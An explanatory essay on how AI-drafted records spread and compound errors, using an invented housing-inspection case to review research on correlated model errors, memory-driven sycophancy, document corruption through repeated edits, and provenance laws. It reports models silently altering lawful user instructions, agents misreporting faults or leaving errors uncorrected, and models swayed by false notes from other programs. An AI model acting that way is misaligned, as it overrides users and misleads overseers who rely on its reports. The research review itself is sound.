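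One study looked for this kind of common influence outside the laboratory and did not find it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but their general movement towards the truth could explain the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so, unlike a new inspector with many reports to write, they had little reason to copy them.

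### When five reports count as one and a half

Commissioners who reviewed the intelligence on Iraq noticed that a daily series of reports on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Statisticians can express this as a number. If *n* sources each have an error of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Independent sources would need to number only

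*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

to give an average just as precise. Five sources at *r* = 0.6 therefore count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 here.

The file on the damp flat might contain the inspector's report, her team leader's approval, a summary for the repairs desk, a letter to the tenant and a contractor's note. All five might give condensation as the cause because of one remark in a chat. If four of them only repeat the first, *r* is 1 and the five documents count as one piece of evidence.

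The formula uses the correlation between errors, not answers, because two good inspectors will often agree simply because both are right. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.52 between five models, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. But the paper calculated that correlation from the models' votes, so agreement on correct answers also raised it, and the models may be more independent than the estimate suggests.

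Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were related, then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Many items were ambiguous, so which answers were wrong is debatable, but even on the easiest items the nine counted as only 2.7 independent judges. People are not fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human judges count as four to six.

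Buying models from different companies helped less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors was made up of models from two different companies. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

Two further studies found similar values for large panels. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions, and *RoPoLL* (2026) had 13 models rate answers on several datasets. The last column is calculated from the formula.

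| Panel | Models or set-ups | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL*, people supplied the reference ratings | 13 | 0.49 | 1.9 |
| *RoPoLL*, GPT-4 supplied the reference ratings | 13 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

The *RoPoLL* datasets differ in other ways too, but the last row suggests that testing a new assistant against records drafted by an older one could be misleading. The two assistants may agree because they resemble each other.

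A panel with a small effective number can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members, whereas Kohli's panel did no better than its best model, or clearly worse, depending on the dataset. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority often outvoted it. When several models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

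The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33% agreement. Some agreement above that level is expected, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for an organisation that wants to use one good model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others, that model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

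Spiro reports a higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and contrasts it with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and all three models share the outcome. If half the questions turned out "yes", the errors of two forecasters who picked numbers between 0 and 1 at random would correlate at 0.75. More telling, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Correlation doesn't measure a constant bias like this, so the effective number of independent sources can be fairly high even when every source is wrong in the same direction.

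### Assistants that read each other's work

Organisations increasingly pass one model's output to another, for instance to check a report or summarise a file. The models can then influence each other as well as share errors. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the participants belonged to the model's own group, such as other AI assistants, and fell to 6.7% when the participants had no group label and the model reasoned before answering. People conformed 32% of the time in a classic experiment without group labels, though on a different task, so models are not obviously more conformist than people.

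Models seem to benefit less from a dissenter than people do, however. In the human experiments, one person who gave the right answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, a correct answer from a member of the majority's own group made no clear difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the dissenter did not, conformity rose to 21.4%. These model results come from answers given without reasoning. When the models reasoned first, most of the effects of group labels disappeared.

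A model that joins the majority may keep traces of its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models that had given in to a unanimous group and found that they still represented the premise of their earlier answer. The final agreement therefore overstated how many had been persuaded. According to *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), discussion can correct a mistaken majority if few models withhold disagreement, but may do worse than a simple vote if many do. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment similarly failed to share facts.

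The kind of statement a model receives also matters. *Trusting the Tool* gave models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from another program, some of them false. False assurances that a safeguard existed reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False claims that a safeguard was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, and the model often searched for the safeguard and found it. If the same pattern holds for damp reports, a second assistant would be more likely to question "the gutter may be the cause" than "no further investigation is necessary".

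## How errors grow when records are reused

The entry "condensation, occupant behaviour" stays in the housing authority's database after the inspector closes the chat that produced it. Another inspector may read it before visiting the same flat next winter, and an assistant may find it while drafting a report on the flat upstairs. The fourth premise is that wrong entries lead to more wrong entries in this way.

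Repeating an error doesn't by itself create another. If the letter to the tenant and the repairs desk's summary both repeat the mistaken entry, the authority has still misjudged only one flat, although its file now looks better supported. If the entry also persuades someone to blame the tenant upstairs, the authority has misjudged two flats. Most experiments on reuse measure repetition, since they put an error into a model's input and check whether it appears in the output. It is harder to test whether an error in one file causes an error in another, and much of the evidence is indirect.

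### Copying forward and summarising

Hospital staff often copy passages from old notes into new ones, and AI assistants now add summaries of earlier notes to the same records. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how both practices affect a model that reads the record later. They took 300 hospital admissions from a database that predates AI-written notes. A model wrote the part of each discharge summary that describes the patient's stay, and the researchers compared its text with the doctor's own. They then added text to the records so that the additions made up between 5% and 50% of the whole. The additions were passages copied from earlier notes, standard filler, or a second model's summaries of the preceding notes.

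The AI summaries made the later text modestly worse, and the harm grew with their number, while copied passages and filler made little difference. When summaries filled half the record, a judging model scored the later text 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, than when copied passages filled half. That is about half the ordinary variation between runs on the same record, so nobody would notice it in a single case. But the later text also moved further from the doctors' versions in all seven models tested. Rewording the copied passages with a model did no harm, so the damage came from the content of the summaries.

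To see what happens to an error, the researchers had a model add a diagnosis that the record did not support to an existing note, worded as a possibility that doctors had not yet ruled out. The main model repeated the diagnosis in its own summary in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does, a difference that could be chance. These summaries almost always still called it a possibility. The usual quality scores did not change. A doctor on the research team reviewed 24 cases and considered only 14 of the added diagnoses realistic examples of the error. The model had repeated seven of those 14 in its summaries, and the doctor thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

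If a mistaken diagnosis had a 25% chance of carrying over each time, and each summary drew only on the one before it, the error would reach the second summary in about 6% of cases. But hospitals keep the original note, so every new summary could repeat the error. With five summaries, each with an independent 25% chance of including it, at least one would contain the error in 76% of cases. Liu and colleagues tested a single round, so this arithmetic only illustrates why it matters whether later writers read the whole file or just the latest summary.

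It is a good sign that the word "possible" survived, because the analysts who built assessments on the Iraqi tanker truck went wrong largely because they lost it. But the housing authority's "cause of damp" field has no way to record that a cause is only possible. If an assistant reads "condensation is one possible cause" in an old report and has to fill in that field for a new one, it must pick a value or leave the field blank. Turning prose into data in this way can remove the uncertainty that the prose recorded.

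Summaries of summaries can also favour some details over others. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had an early version of ChatGPT summarise short texts and then summarise its own summaries. Details that fitted gender stereotypes survived better than those that did not, as they do when people retell stories. The belief that tenants cause damp by drying their washing indoors is a kind of stereotype too. If it has the same advantage, mentions of the clothes horse will survive more rounds of summarising than mentions of the gutter, even when nobody in the chain has expressed a view.

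Records can also omit failed attempts to find something out. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single agents that searched the web with agents that delegated the search to another agent and received only its final answer. On questions where a website blocked a page, the single agents were right about 73% of the time, and those that delegated were right 52% to 54% of the time. The delegating agent could not see which source had failed, which probably made it less likely to look elsewhere. Blocked pages were also more common under delegation, so the affected questions may have differed. The authority's board is in a similar position if some inspectors could not reach the outside wall and the yearly summary leaves that out.

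### Assistants that remember their users

Many assistants now keep memories, which are short notes that software extracts from a user's past chats and adds to later ones. Suppose the inspector remarks in March that damp on this estate is always condensation. In April she uploads her notes on a new flat and leaves out her opinion, as a careful employer might ask her to, but the assistant still receives it through a memory of the March chat.

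Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured the effect with invented chats in which a user held a misconception. After each chat, they asked a model a related question in neutral terms. They used 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which most people agree. They counted how often the model switched from an answer it had got right without any history to the one the user's misconception favoured. In one condition the model could read the whole chat. In the others it received only what one of three commercial memory systems had stored.

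On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the wrong answer 1.6% of the time when given the whole chat and 40.2% of the time when given snippets from a memory system called Mem0. The effect was much smaller on scientific questions, where GPT-5.2 switched 1.1% of the time with the whole chat and between 2.6% and 3.7% with the memory systems. The cause of damp is a factual matter, but determining it from a page of notes takes a lot of judgment, so the effect in the housing case probably falls somewhere between these results.

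The table gives the percentage of switched answers on the moral dilemmas, depending on how the earlier chat had gone.

| What happened in the earlier chat | Whole chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant supported the user's mistake | 15.5 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 24.8 |
| The assistant objected and the user did not give way | 5.3 | 42.1 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| The assistant objected and the user accepted the correction | 0.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

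With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had agreed or objected, because the system mostly stored what the user had said. It kept an average of little more than one snippet per moral dilemma. Replacing the snippets with summaries of similar length that covered both speakers cut the switching rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, so shortness was not the main problem. The label also mattered. A model that received the full chat presented as stored memories switched 21.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% when the same text came with a minimal instruction.

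A user's retraction cut the Mem0 rate from 42.1% to 6.9%. A retraction is only possible if the user learns of the mistake and tells the assistant. If a roofer discovers the gutter months later and reports it to the repairs desk, the assistant's note about the inspector's opinion stays unchanged.

Accurate memories also helped models correct their mistakes. When the user had been right and the model originally wrong, the memories led it to the right answer in up to 87% of the moral cases and 38% to 43% of the scientific ones. Bensal and colleagues conclude that memory corrects answers as readily as it corrupts them. The comparison slightly overstates how well memory corrects, since models got few of the moral dilemmas wrong unaided, and those were presumably the ones they were least sure of. On the scientific questions, models given the whole chat corrected about as many errors as those given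 the snippets. Still, the result means that correct entries can also spread through reuse.

Other tests found larger effects on facts. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a memory of a user's false belief before asking objective questions. One such memory was that the user had learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer matching the false belief 52.3% of the time, compared with 24.3% when it saw only the question, and its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. The models that Bensal and colleagues tested on science started from a much higher accuracy. As in the experiments on single remarks, a stored opinion seems to mislead a model most when the model is unsure of the answer.

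Xiang and colleagues' benchmark also covers memories that are true but apply to something else. For example, a user's preference for concise writing should not make an assistant leave required details out of a team report. If an inspector once asked for shorter write-ups, an assistant could similarly omit the line about the gutter, even though the inspector never expressed an opinion about damp.

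*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on 200 tests of whether memories make models sycophantic. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that caused the most failures. The figure therefore shows that well-chosen memories can make almost any model fail, but not how often ordinary memories do.

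### Search results and rewritten articles

An assistant may also search the organisation's own files before it drafts a report. Old reports then serve as evidence for new ones, and as assistants write more of the files, the search returns more of their earlier output. *When Generated Information Returns* (Yi Liu, 2026) simulated such a cycle with news articles about twelve facts, such as where NASA held a briefing. Four models each wrote two articles per round for five rounds. Their input always included six items with a false version of the fact and two with the true version. From the third round on, the models in one branch also received the two articles from the previous round, while those in the other received more outside material instead.

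In the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim in the branch that reused articles, compared with 85 of 96 in the other branch. However, fewer articles endorsed the claim in the branch with reuse (14, compared with 22). An article might say that most posts in the community placed the briefing in Houston, without asserting that it took place there. This wording sounds careful, but it still gives the next writer every detail needed to repeat the mistake.

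The evidence for this rise is not very solid, because one model, Kimi K2.6, accounts for six of the seven extra articles. The number barely changed in the other three models. False items also outnumbered true ones by three to one, so most articles would have contained the error anyway, which left little room for an increase. A second judging model counted fewer false claims in both branches, but its results went in the same directions.

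In a further test, Liu removed the false detail from past articles, so that posts which "place the event in Houston" now placed it "in one location". Two of the models then wrote the next articles. Without the edit, 35 of 48 new articles repeated the error without rejecting it, compared with 36 with the edit. In a second run, the count was 36 in both cases. The models found the false version in the outside material, which still contained it. The test was weak because fewer than half of the past articles contained a detail that Liu could remove under the experiment's rules.

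An organisation that corrects one document should expect little benefit while others still contain the same error. If the authority amends the board's summary but not the inspection reports, next year's summary will repeat the mistake. To find every affected document, someone has to know which documents were based on which others.

*Spiral of Silence*, an earlier study that Liu cites, repeatedly added generated answers to a searchable collection and found that they could push human-written material down the search rankings. In the housing authority, the inspector's rough notes could rank below the polished reports that assistants wrote from them. A search would then return several versions of one opinion but not the moisture reading that might have contradicted it.

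### Repeated editing

Some records, such as the maintenance history of a block of flats, are never finished and may be updated dozens of times. An assistant that rewrites the whole document each time can damage parts that nobody asked it to change. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this damage with pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them again in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference is damage. The researchers chained ten such pairs, or 20 edits, on real documents from 52 fields of work.

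All 19 models lost content. The table shows how closely documents from the best three matched the originals, where a score of 100 means no loss.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

These three lost a quarter on average, and the average across all the models was half. The scores compare content, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe lowers the score, but reordering the ingredients doesn't. The damage usually consisted of a few serious errors, which are easy to miss. Someone who checked Gemini's work after the first two edits would have found a nearly intact document and might have stopped checking.

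This is corruption rather than sycophancy, because none of the instructions expressed a view about what the documents should say. A model that drops details at random should lose the clothes horse about as often as the gutter. But random losses can still make an existing slant harder to detect. Once an update has dropped the gutter from the maintenance history, the next reader will find no reason there to question the word "condensation".

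Microsoft, where the three researchers work, later described the benchmark as a stress test. Its *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* points out that no person checked the documents between edits and that the software around the models was basic. It adds that current commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, but gives no measurements for them. The damage depended heavily on the kind of document. Python programs lost less than 1% on average, while models generally did worse on ordinary prose and in specialised fields.

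The suppliers have since released stronger models, which may well lose less in the same test, but these still make changes without telling the user. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instruction without saying so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. The study looked at single drafts, not long series of edits, and the models were overruling their users rather than flattering them. However, an unannounced change to a clause can enter the file as easily as a flattering one.

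Automatic checks after each edit catch some damage but can miss changes they don't test for. In *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), models repaired document files that would no longer convert into a readable page. Between 13.6% and 18.5% of the repairs that made the files convert again also materially altered the text. Asking for another round of improvement can make a text worse. In *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026), an experiment on English-to-German translation, one round of AI corrections raised the quality, but a second round lowered it in six of seven cases.

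### Training on old records

Reuse is slowest when an organisation trains a model on its own files, or when a developer trains one on text that includes other models' output. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models deteriorate if each generation is trained on text that the previous one produced. They called this model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and the output gradually becomes less varied.

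Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that these experiments mostly discarded the original data after each generation, whereas in practice old text remains available. When they added generated data to the original data instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. They showed why in a simple case, fitting a straight line to noisy data. If each generation learns only from the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, each generation adds less error than the one before, in the pattern 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first generation. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues later argued, however, that even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Developers now train models on a lot of generated text after filtering it for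 quality, so the early prediction of inevitable decline has not held up.

Neither side of this debate was mainly concerned with slant. The authority's model can go wrong in a single generation, because a model trained on reports that blame tenants will learn to blame tenants. Keeping the original data helps only if those data are sound, and inspectors may have blamed tenants before they had assistants. Filtering can make the slant worse if the authority trains on the reports that authors signed without changes, because this selects the drafts they agreed with.

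Liu and colleagues distinguish model collapse, which happens in training, from the effects they measured, which occur whenever a model reads generated text. These effects are immediate and don't require training a new model. They are also easier to undo, because the organisation can correct or remove the document, whereas a trained model keeps what it has learned until someone retrains it.

Predictive policing is a well-studied example of a model that influences its own future records. Some police departments have used software that predicts from past records where crime will occur and sends patrols there. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes are added to the records. In 2018, Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled this loop as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. A ball drawn at random determines where the patrol goes, and each crime found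 there adds another ball of that colour. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, the patrols eventually all go there. If crime is equal, the split of patrols can settle almost anywhere, depending on the starting records and early luck.

The housing authority's ranking model could create the same loop by sending inspectors to the homes it considers most likely to need repairs. The records would then exaggerate the difference between blocks even if every inspector reported accurately. Ensign and colleagues proposed giving less weight to a discovery when the software had made the visit more likely. They also showed that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because these reports don't depend on patrols. Tenants' complaints could do the same for the authority, as long as its staff don't file them under condensation.

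### A simple model of growth and repair

Nobody knows how these effects combine in a real organisation, but a small model with invented numbers can at least show which quantities matter. Suppose the authority keeps one current entry for the cause of damp in each home, and staff review the entries once a year. Let

- *x* be the share of entries that are wrong at the start of the year;
- *s* be the rate at which new slant turns right entries wrong, whatever the other records contain;
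- *a* be the rate at which wrong entries mislead later authors, so that a share *ax* of the right entries goes wrong in a year because of errors elsewhere in the database;
- *c* be the correction rate, so that repairs remove *cx* in a year.

Only right entries can go wrong, and they make up 1 − *x* of the total. The change in *x* over one year is therefore

(1 − *x*)(*s* + *ax*) − *cx*

If *s* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, new slant spoils 2% of the right entries each year and the authority repairs 10% of the wrong ones. If nobody reuses the records, *a* is zero, and the share of wrong entries rises until new errors equal repairs, at *s*/(*s* + *c*), or 17%. If *a* is 0.15 instead, a database with a fifth of its entries wrong would mislead authors about 3% of the remaining homes each year. The share of wrong entries would then level off at 48%.

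| Share of wrong entries after | Without reuse (*a* = 0) | With reuse (*a* = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4% | 4% |
| 5 years | 8% | 10% |
| 10 years | 12% | 21% |
| 20 years | 15% | 37% |
| Long run | 17% | 48% |

For the first two years the columns are nearly the same, because there are few wrong entries to mislead anyone. A two-year trial of an assistant could therefore look harmless in either case.

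Suppose next that the authority eliminates new slant, so *s* = 0, but the database still contains old errors. When *x* is small, nearly all the other entries are right, and the wrong ones produce new errors at a rate of about *ax* while repairs remove *cx*. If *a* is less than *c*, the errors die out. If *a* is greater than *c*, each wrong entry produces more than one new error, on average, before someone repairs it, just as a disease spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. As errors spread, fewer right entries remain to be corrupted, and the growth stops at *x* = 1 − *c*/*a*. With *a* = 0.15 and *c* = 0.10, a third of the entries would stay wrong indefinitely, even with no new slant.

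Reuse still does harm below this threshold. With *a* = 0.08, errors can't sustain themselves without new slant, but as long as it keeps arriving at 2% a year, they settle at 31%, nearly twice the level without reuse. If the slant stopped, the last few per cent would take more than 30 years to halve.

The model treats every wrong entry as equally likely to mislead every author. But a report on one flat mostly affects reports on the rest of its block, so real errors would probably cluster. The model also holds the correction rate, *c*, constant. A team leader who judges reports by whether they look like the others will catch fewer errors as wrong entries become more common, so *c* would fall as the need for correction grew.

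The most important omission works in the other direction. Right entries can also put later authors right, as accurate memories did in the experiment by Bensal and colleagues. If they correct wrong entries at a rate *b*(1 − *x*), the yearly change becomes

(1 − *x*)(*s* + (*a* − *b*)*x*) − *cx*

Errors then sustain themselves only if *a* exceeds *b* + *c*. If *a* and *b* are equal, the two effects of reuse cancel out and the share of wrong entries settles at 17% again. If *b* is larger, reuse lowers that share. With *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.25, it settles between 9% and 10%. No published study gives values for *a*, *b* and *c* in a real organisation, so we cannot use the model to predict whether the authority's records would get better or worse.

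### What would make records damp errors

A right entry can correct a wrong one only if it gives the reader some reason to prefer it. "Gutter overflowing above the wet patch" gives a later inspector something to check. "Building fault" in a database field gives only a conclusion, which the reader will reject if more of the neighbouring entries list condensation. Records that keep the observations with the conclusions should therefore have a higher *b*, and a new visit raises it further because the inspector can examine the wall independently of the file. A revision that an assistant writes entirely from old reports adds no independent evidence.

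Even when an error is found, it may not be corrected. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gave coding agents a program to repair and an instruction file that misdescribed the program's layout. The agents worked around the mistake and finished the job. Some mentioned the wrong path in their final reports, but none corrected the file or suggested that anyone should, so the next agent would face the same mistake. The agents had not been told to maintain the file. Similarly, a roofer who has not been told to maintain the authority's records could mend the gutter and close the repair job without ever seeing the "cause of damp" field. The flat would be repaired, but the error would remain in the record.

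Some corrections are themselves wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents that damaged correct work after being falsely told it was faulty. In one case, a company's system was sending its logs to the only server cluster that still accepted them. After a complaint about missing logs, one agent left this setup in place and reported that the provider was at fault. Another switched the logs back to a cluster that the provider had closed to new data. An authority that counted every changed entry as a repair would overestimate *c* if some of its staff or assistants behaved like the second agent.

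Smaller edits protect the rest of a document. *PatchWrite* (2026), a drafting tool, lets a model change only a marked passage and keeps the change only if the document still converts properly and its figures still match the evidence. In a small test with planted faults, this method left the surrounding material intact every time, whereas rewriting the whole section never did. The test used short scientific articles, but a maintenance history could work the same way if each update added a dated entry and left the old ones unchanged.

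A system can also learn from the errors it finds. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns documents into linked reference pages and the software keeps an "Error Book". When a check finds a fault, the software records the probable cause, writes a rule against it, adds the rule to the instructions for future pages and repairs the pages already affected. In the model of error growth, this both lowers *s* and raises *c*. Faulty links and references made up a large part of the errors the system found. For content, it checks whether the sources support each statement and whether pages contradict each other. The report on the damp flat would pass both of these checks, since its sentences were true and the reports on the neighbouring flats agreed with it.

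## What data provenance can show and what it cannot

Suppose a roofer discovers that the gutter caused the mould after all. To correct its records, the housing authority has to find out how "condensation, occupant behaviour" got into the database and which later documents relied on it. Both tasks depend on provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, who or what produced it, and how people or software changed it.

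### The history of one report

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has published a general model for recording provenance called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which can be used to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. The documentation for prov, a software library that implements the model, defines the model's terms. An entity is a thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a document or a photograph. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. A derivation links an entity to an earlier one it came from.

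The table applies these terms to the report on the damp flat.

| Activity | Entities it used | Entities it produced | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | The flat | Notes and moisture reading | Inspector |
| Drafting | Notes, her remark in the chat, the authority's standing instructions | First draft and proposed cause | Inspector, with the assistant acting for her |
| Signing | First draft | Signed report and database entry | Inspector |
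| Approval | Signed report | Approved report | Team leader |
| Yearly count | Entries from 2,000 reports | Board summary | The authority's analysts |

W3C's *PROV-N*, a notation for recording such histories, includes three special kinds of derivation: revision, quotation and primary source. The signed report is a revision of the first draft. A letter to the tenant that repeats a sentence from the report contains a quotation. The notes are a primary source, because the inspector wrote them from direct experience. Anyone who followed these links back from the five documents in the flat's file would find that they all came from one visit and one remark, and would know not to count them as five pieces of evidence.

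PROV also distinguishes between using a piece of information and deriving something from it. The drafting step used the inspector's remark, but only a second draft written without the remark could show that the cause given in the draft came from it. A good history includes the material needed to make that comparison.

PROV also doesn't guarantee that a history is correct. According to the documentation for prov, PROV captures someone's account of what happened, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV. An inspector could state that she drafted the report from her notes alone, even though she had also given her opinion in the chat. An automatic log is less likely to be wrong than her memory, but it covers only what happened inside the software.

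According to the ISO standard on records, iTeh Standards' *ISO 15489-1:2016*, records should be authentic and usable and have integrity, as well as being reliable, as described earlier, with metadata to support these qualities. An authentic record is what it is presented as, and one with integrity is complete and unaltered. The damp report does well on both because the inspector signed it on the stated date and nobody has changed it since. A reader might object, though, that it presents the assistant's choice of emphasis as hers. Dates, signatures and logs can settle most questions about authenticity and integrity, but not whether the report is a full and accurate account of the flat.

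### What an entry would need to carry

To trace a slant in an AI-drafted entry, the authority would need to keep seven things.

| Item | What it makes possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sources, such as notes, readings and photographs | Checking what the report left out | Most of the storage, and pictures of people's homes |
| Model, version and standing instructions | Finding every report from a faulty version | The supplier has to disclose its changes |
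| The author's whole request, including any stated view | Repeating the draft without the view | Offhand remarks may come out in a complaint or a court case |
| The untouched first draft | Separating the assistant's wording from later changes | The file keeps false statements that the author removed |
| The edits, with names and times | Seeing who added or deleted the gutter | Managers can use them to monitor staff |
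| The reviewer, and which documents they opened | Knowing whether anyone could have compared the report with the notes | One person becomes answerable for a missed error |
| Links to later documents | Finding everything that relied on a wrong entry | Every system that reuses the record has to maintain them |

Storage is a minor problem for text, though recordings are far larger. A 500-word draft takes about 3 kilobytes, so a year's 2,000 first drafts would need about 6 megabytes, roughly the size of two phone photographs.

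Privacy is a more serious problem. A social worker deleted invented suicidal thoughts from one first draft, but a council that kept first drafts would still have them on file. If its assistant could search those drafts, the invented thoughts might turn up in a later report, so stored drafts need to be excluded from ordinary searches.

Keeping requests would also change what people write. Some inspectors would leave their opinions out of the chat, which might make the drafts better. Others might use a chatbot on their own phones, and the authority would then have no record of those chats. Even if the authority keeps a complete request, it may not be able to repeat it exactly, because suppliers withdraw old models.

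### What one product keeps

Draft One, Axon's tool for writing police reports, is the best-documented example of how a product handles these items. In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of it based on public records and Axon's manuals. At the time, the tool's first draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. The logs for a report showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not what the draft contained.

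According to EFF, some police departments, including the one in Lafayette, Indiana, had no way to list the reports the tool had helped write. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a four-month period by searching for a sentence in each one that named the tool. That sentence was more useful for tracing reports there than the software's own logs. EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but its account of the missing drafts matches Axon's.

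Axon has since changed the product. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes usage reports that cover all of a department's officers. It also describes an option to keep the original draft, which Axon had announced for December 2025. The option is available only in the United States and is off until an administrator turns it on. The audit trail also includes the basic incident details the officer entered, which would help anyone test whether those details had slanted the draft.

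Before the tool writes anything, officers can type or dictate extra details. In its guide, Axon (2025) says these may include their "rationale for decisions" and tells officers to think of them as an informal memo "for your eyes only". The software records that officers added something but doesn't store what it was. Suppose an officer dictates that a man was looking for a fight, and the draft describes him as aggressive. Someone who later compared the draft with the signed report would find the word in both and might conclude that it came from the recording, when it was the officer's opinion.

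The software does not store the edited versions either. It can be set to delete drafts automatically when the department deletes the underlying footage, but the guide warns departments not to use this setting if they must keep the report longer than the footage. When staff black out part of a narrative in a partly sealed case, the software deletes the whole original draft. This protects the people the sealed passage concerned, but it means later auditors cannot consult the draft.

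A newer plan could make the history harder to follow. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* explains how Draft One would learn a department's preferences by comparing its drafts with the department's finished reports. A model would extract rules from each pair, a second pass would combine them, and the software would keep those found in more than 60% of pairs. It would delete its temporary copies and intermediate rules within six hours. Axon says the rules would cover style and formatting, not the content of cases, and that the original drafts and reports would stay where they are.

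Style is hard to separate from content, however. If most housing inspectors changed "a possible cause" to "the cause", software like this could treat the change as preferred terminology and apply it to everyone's drafts. The filter that removes details of individual cases would not remove this change, because many inspectors make it. An auditor who found the resulting rule could not tell which reports had produced it.

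Jay Stanley of the ACLU argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2026) that companies selling both drafting tools and other police technology have an interest in how reports describe their products. Axon, for instance, sells both a drafting tool and Tasers. The model and version field partly addresses this concern about incentives, since an auditor could compare reports from before and after an update. The field would also let an organisation identify the reports it drafted while OpenAI's overly agreeable update was in use in April 2025.

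### Laws on AI-written records

California now requires police to keep part of this history. SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. According to *California SB 524* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, an official report written wholly or partly by AI must say so and name every AI program used. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first draft and a record of who used the AI and which footage was used.

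Keeping an AI draft creates legal risk because it gives the defence something to question. But without the draft, EFF points out, an officer caught in a contradiction can say that the AI wrote that part. California reduced the risk of keeping drafts by specifying that a draft does not count as the officer's statement.

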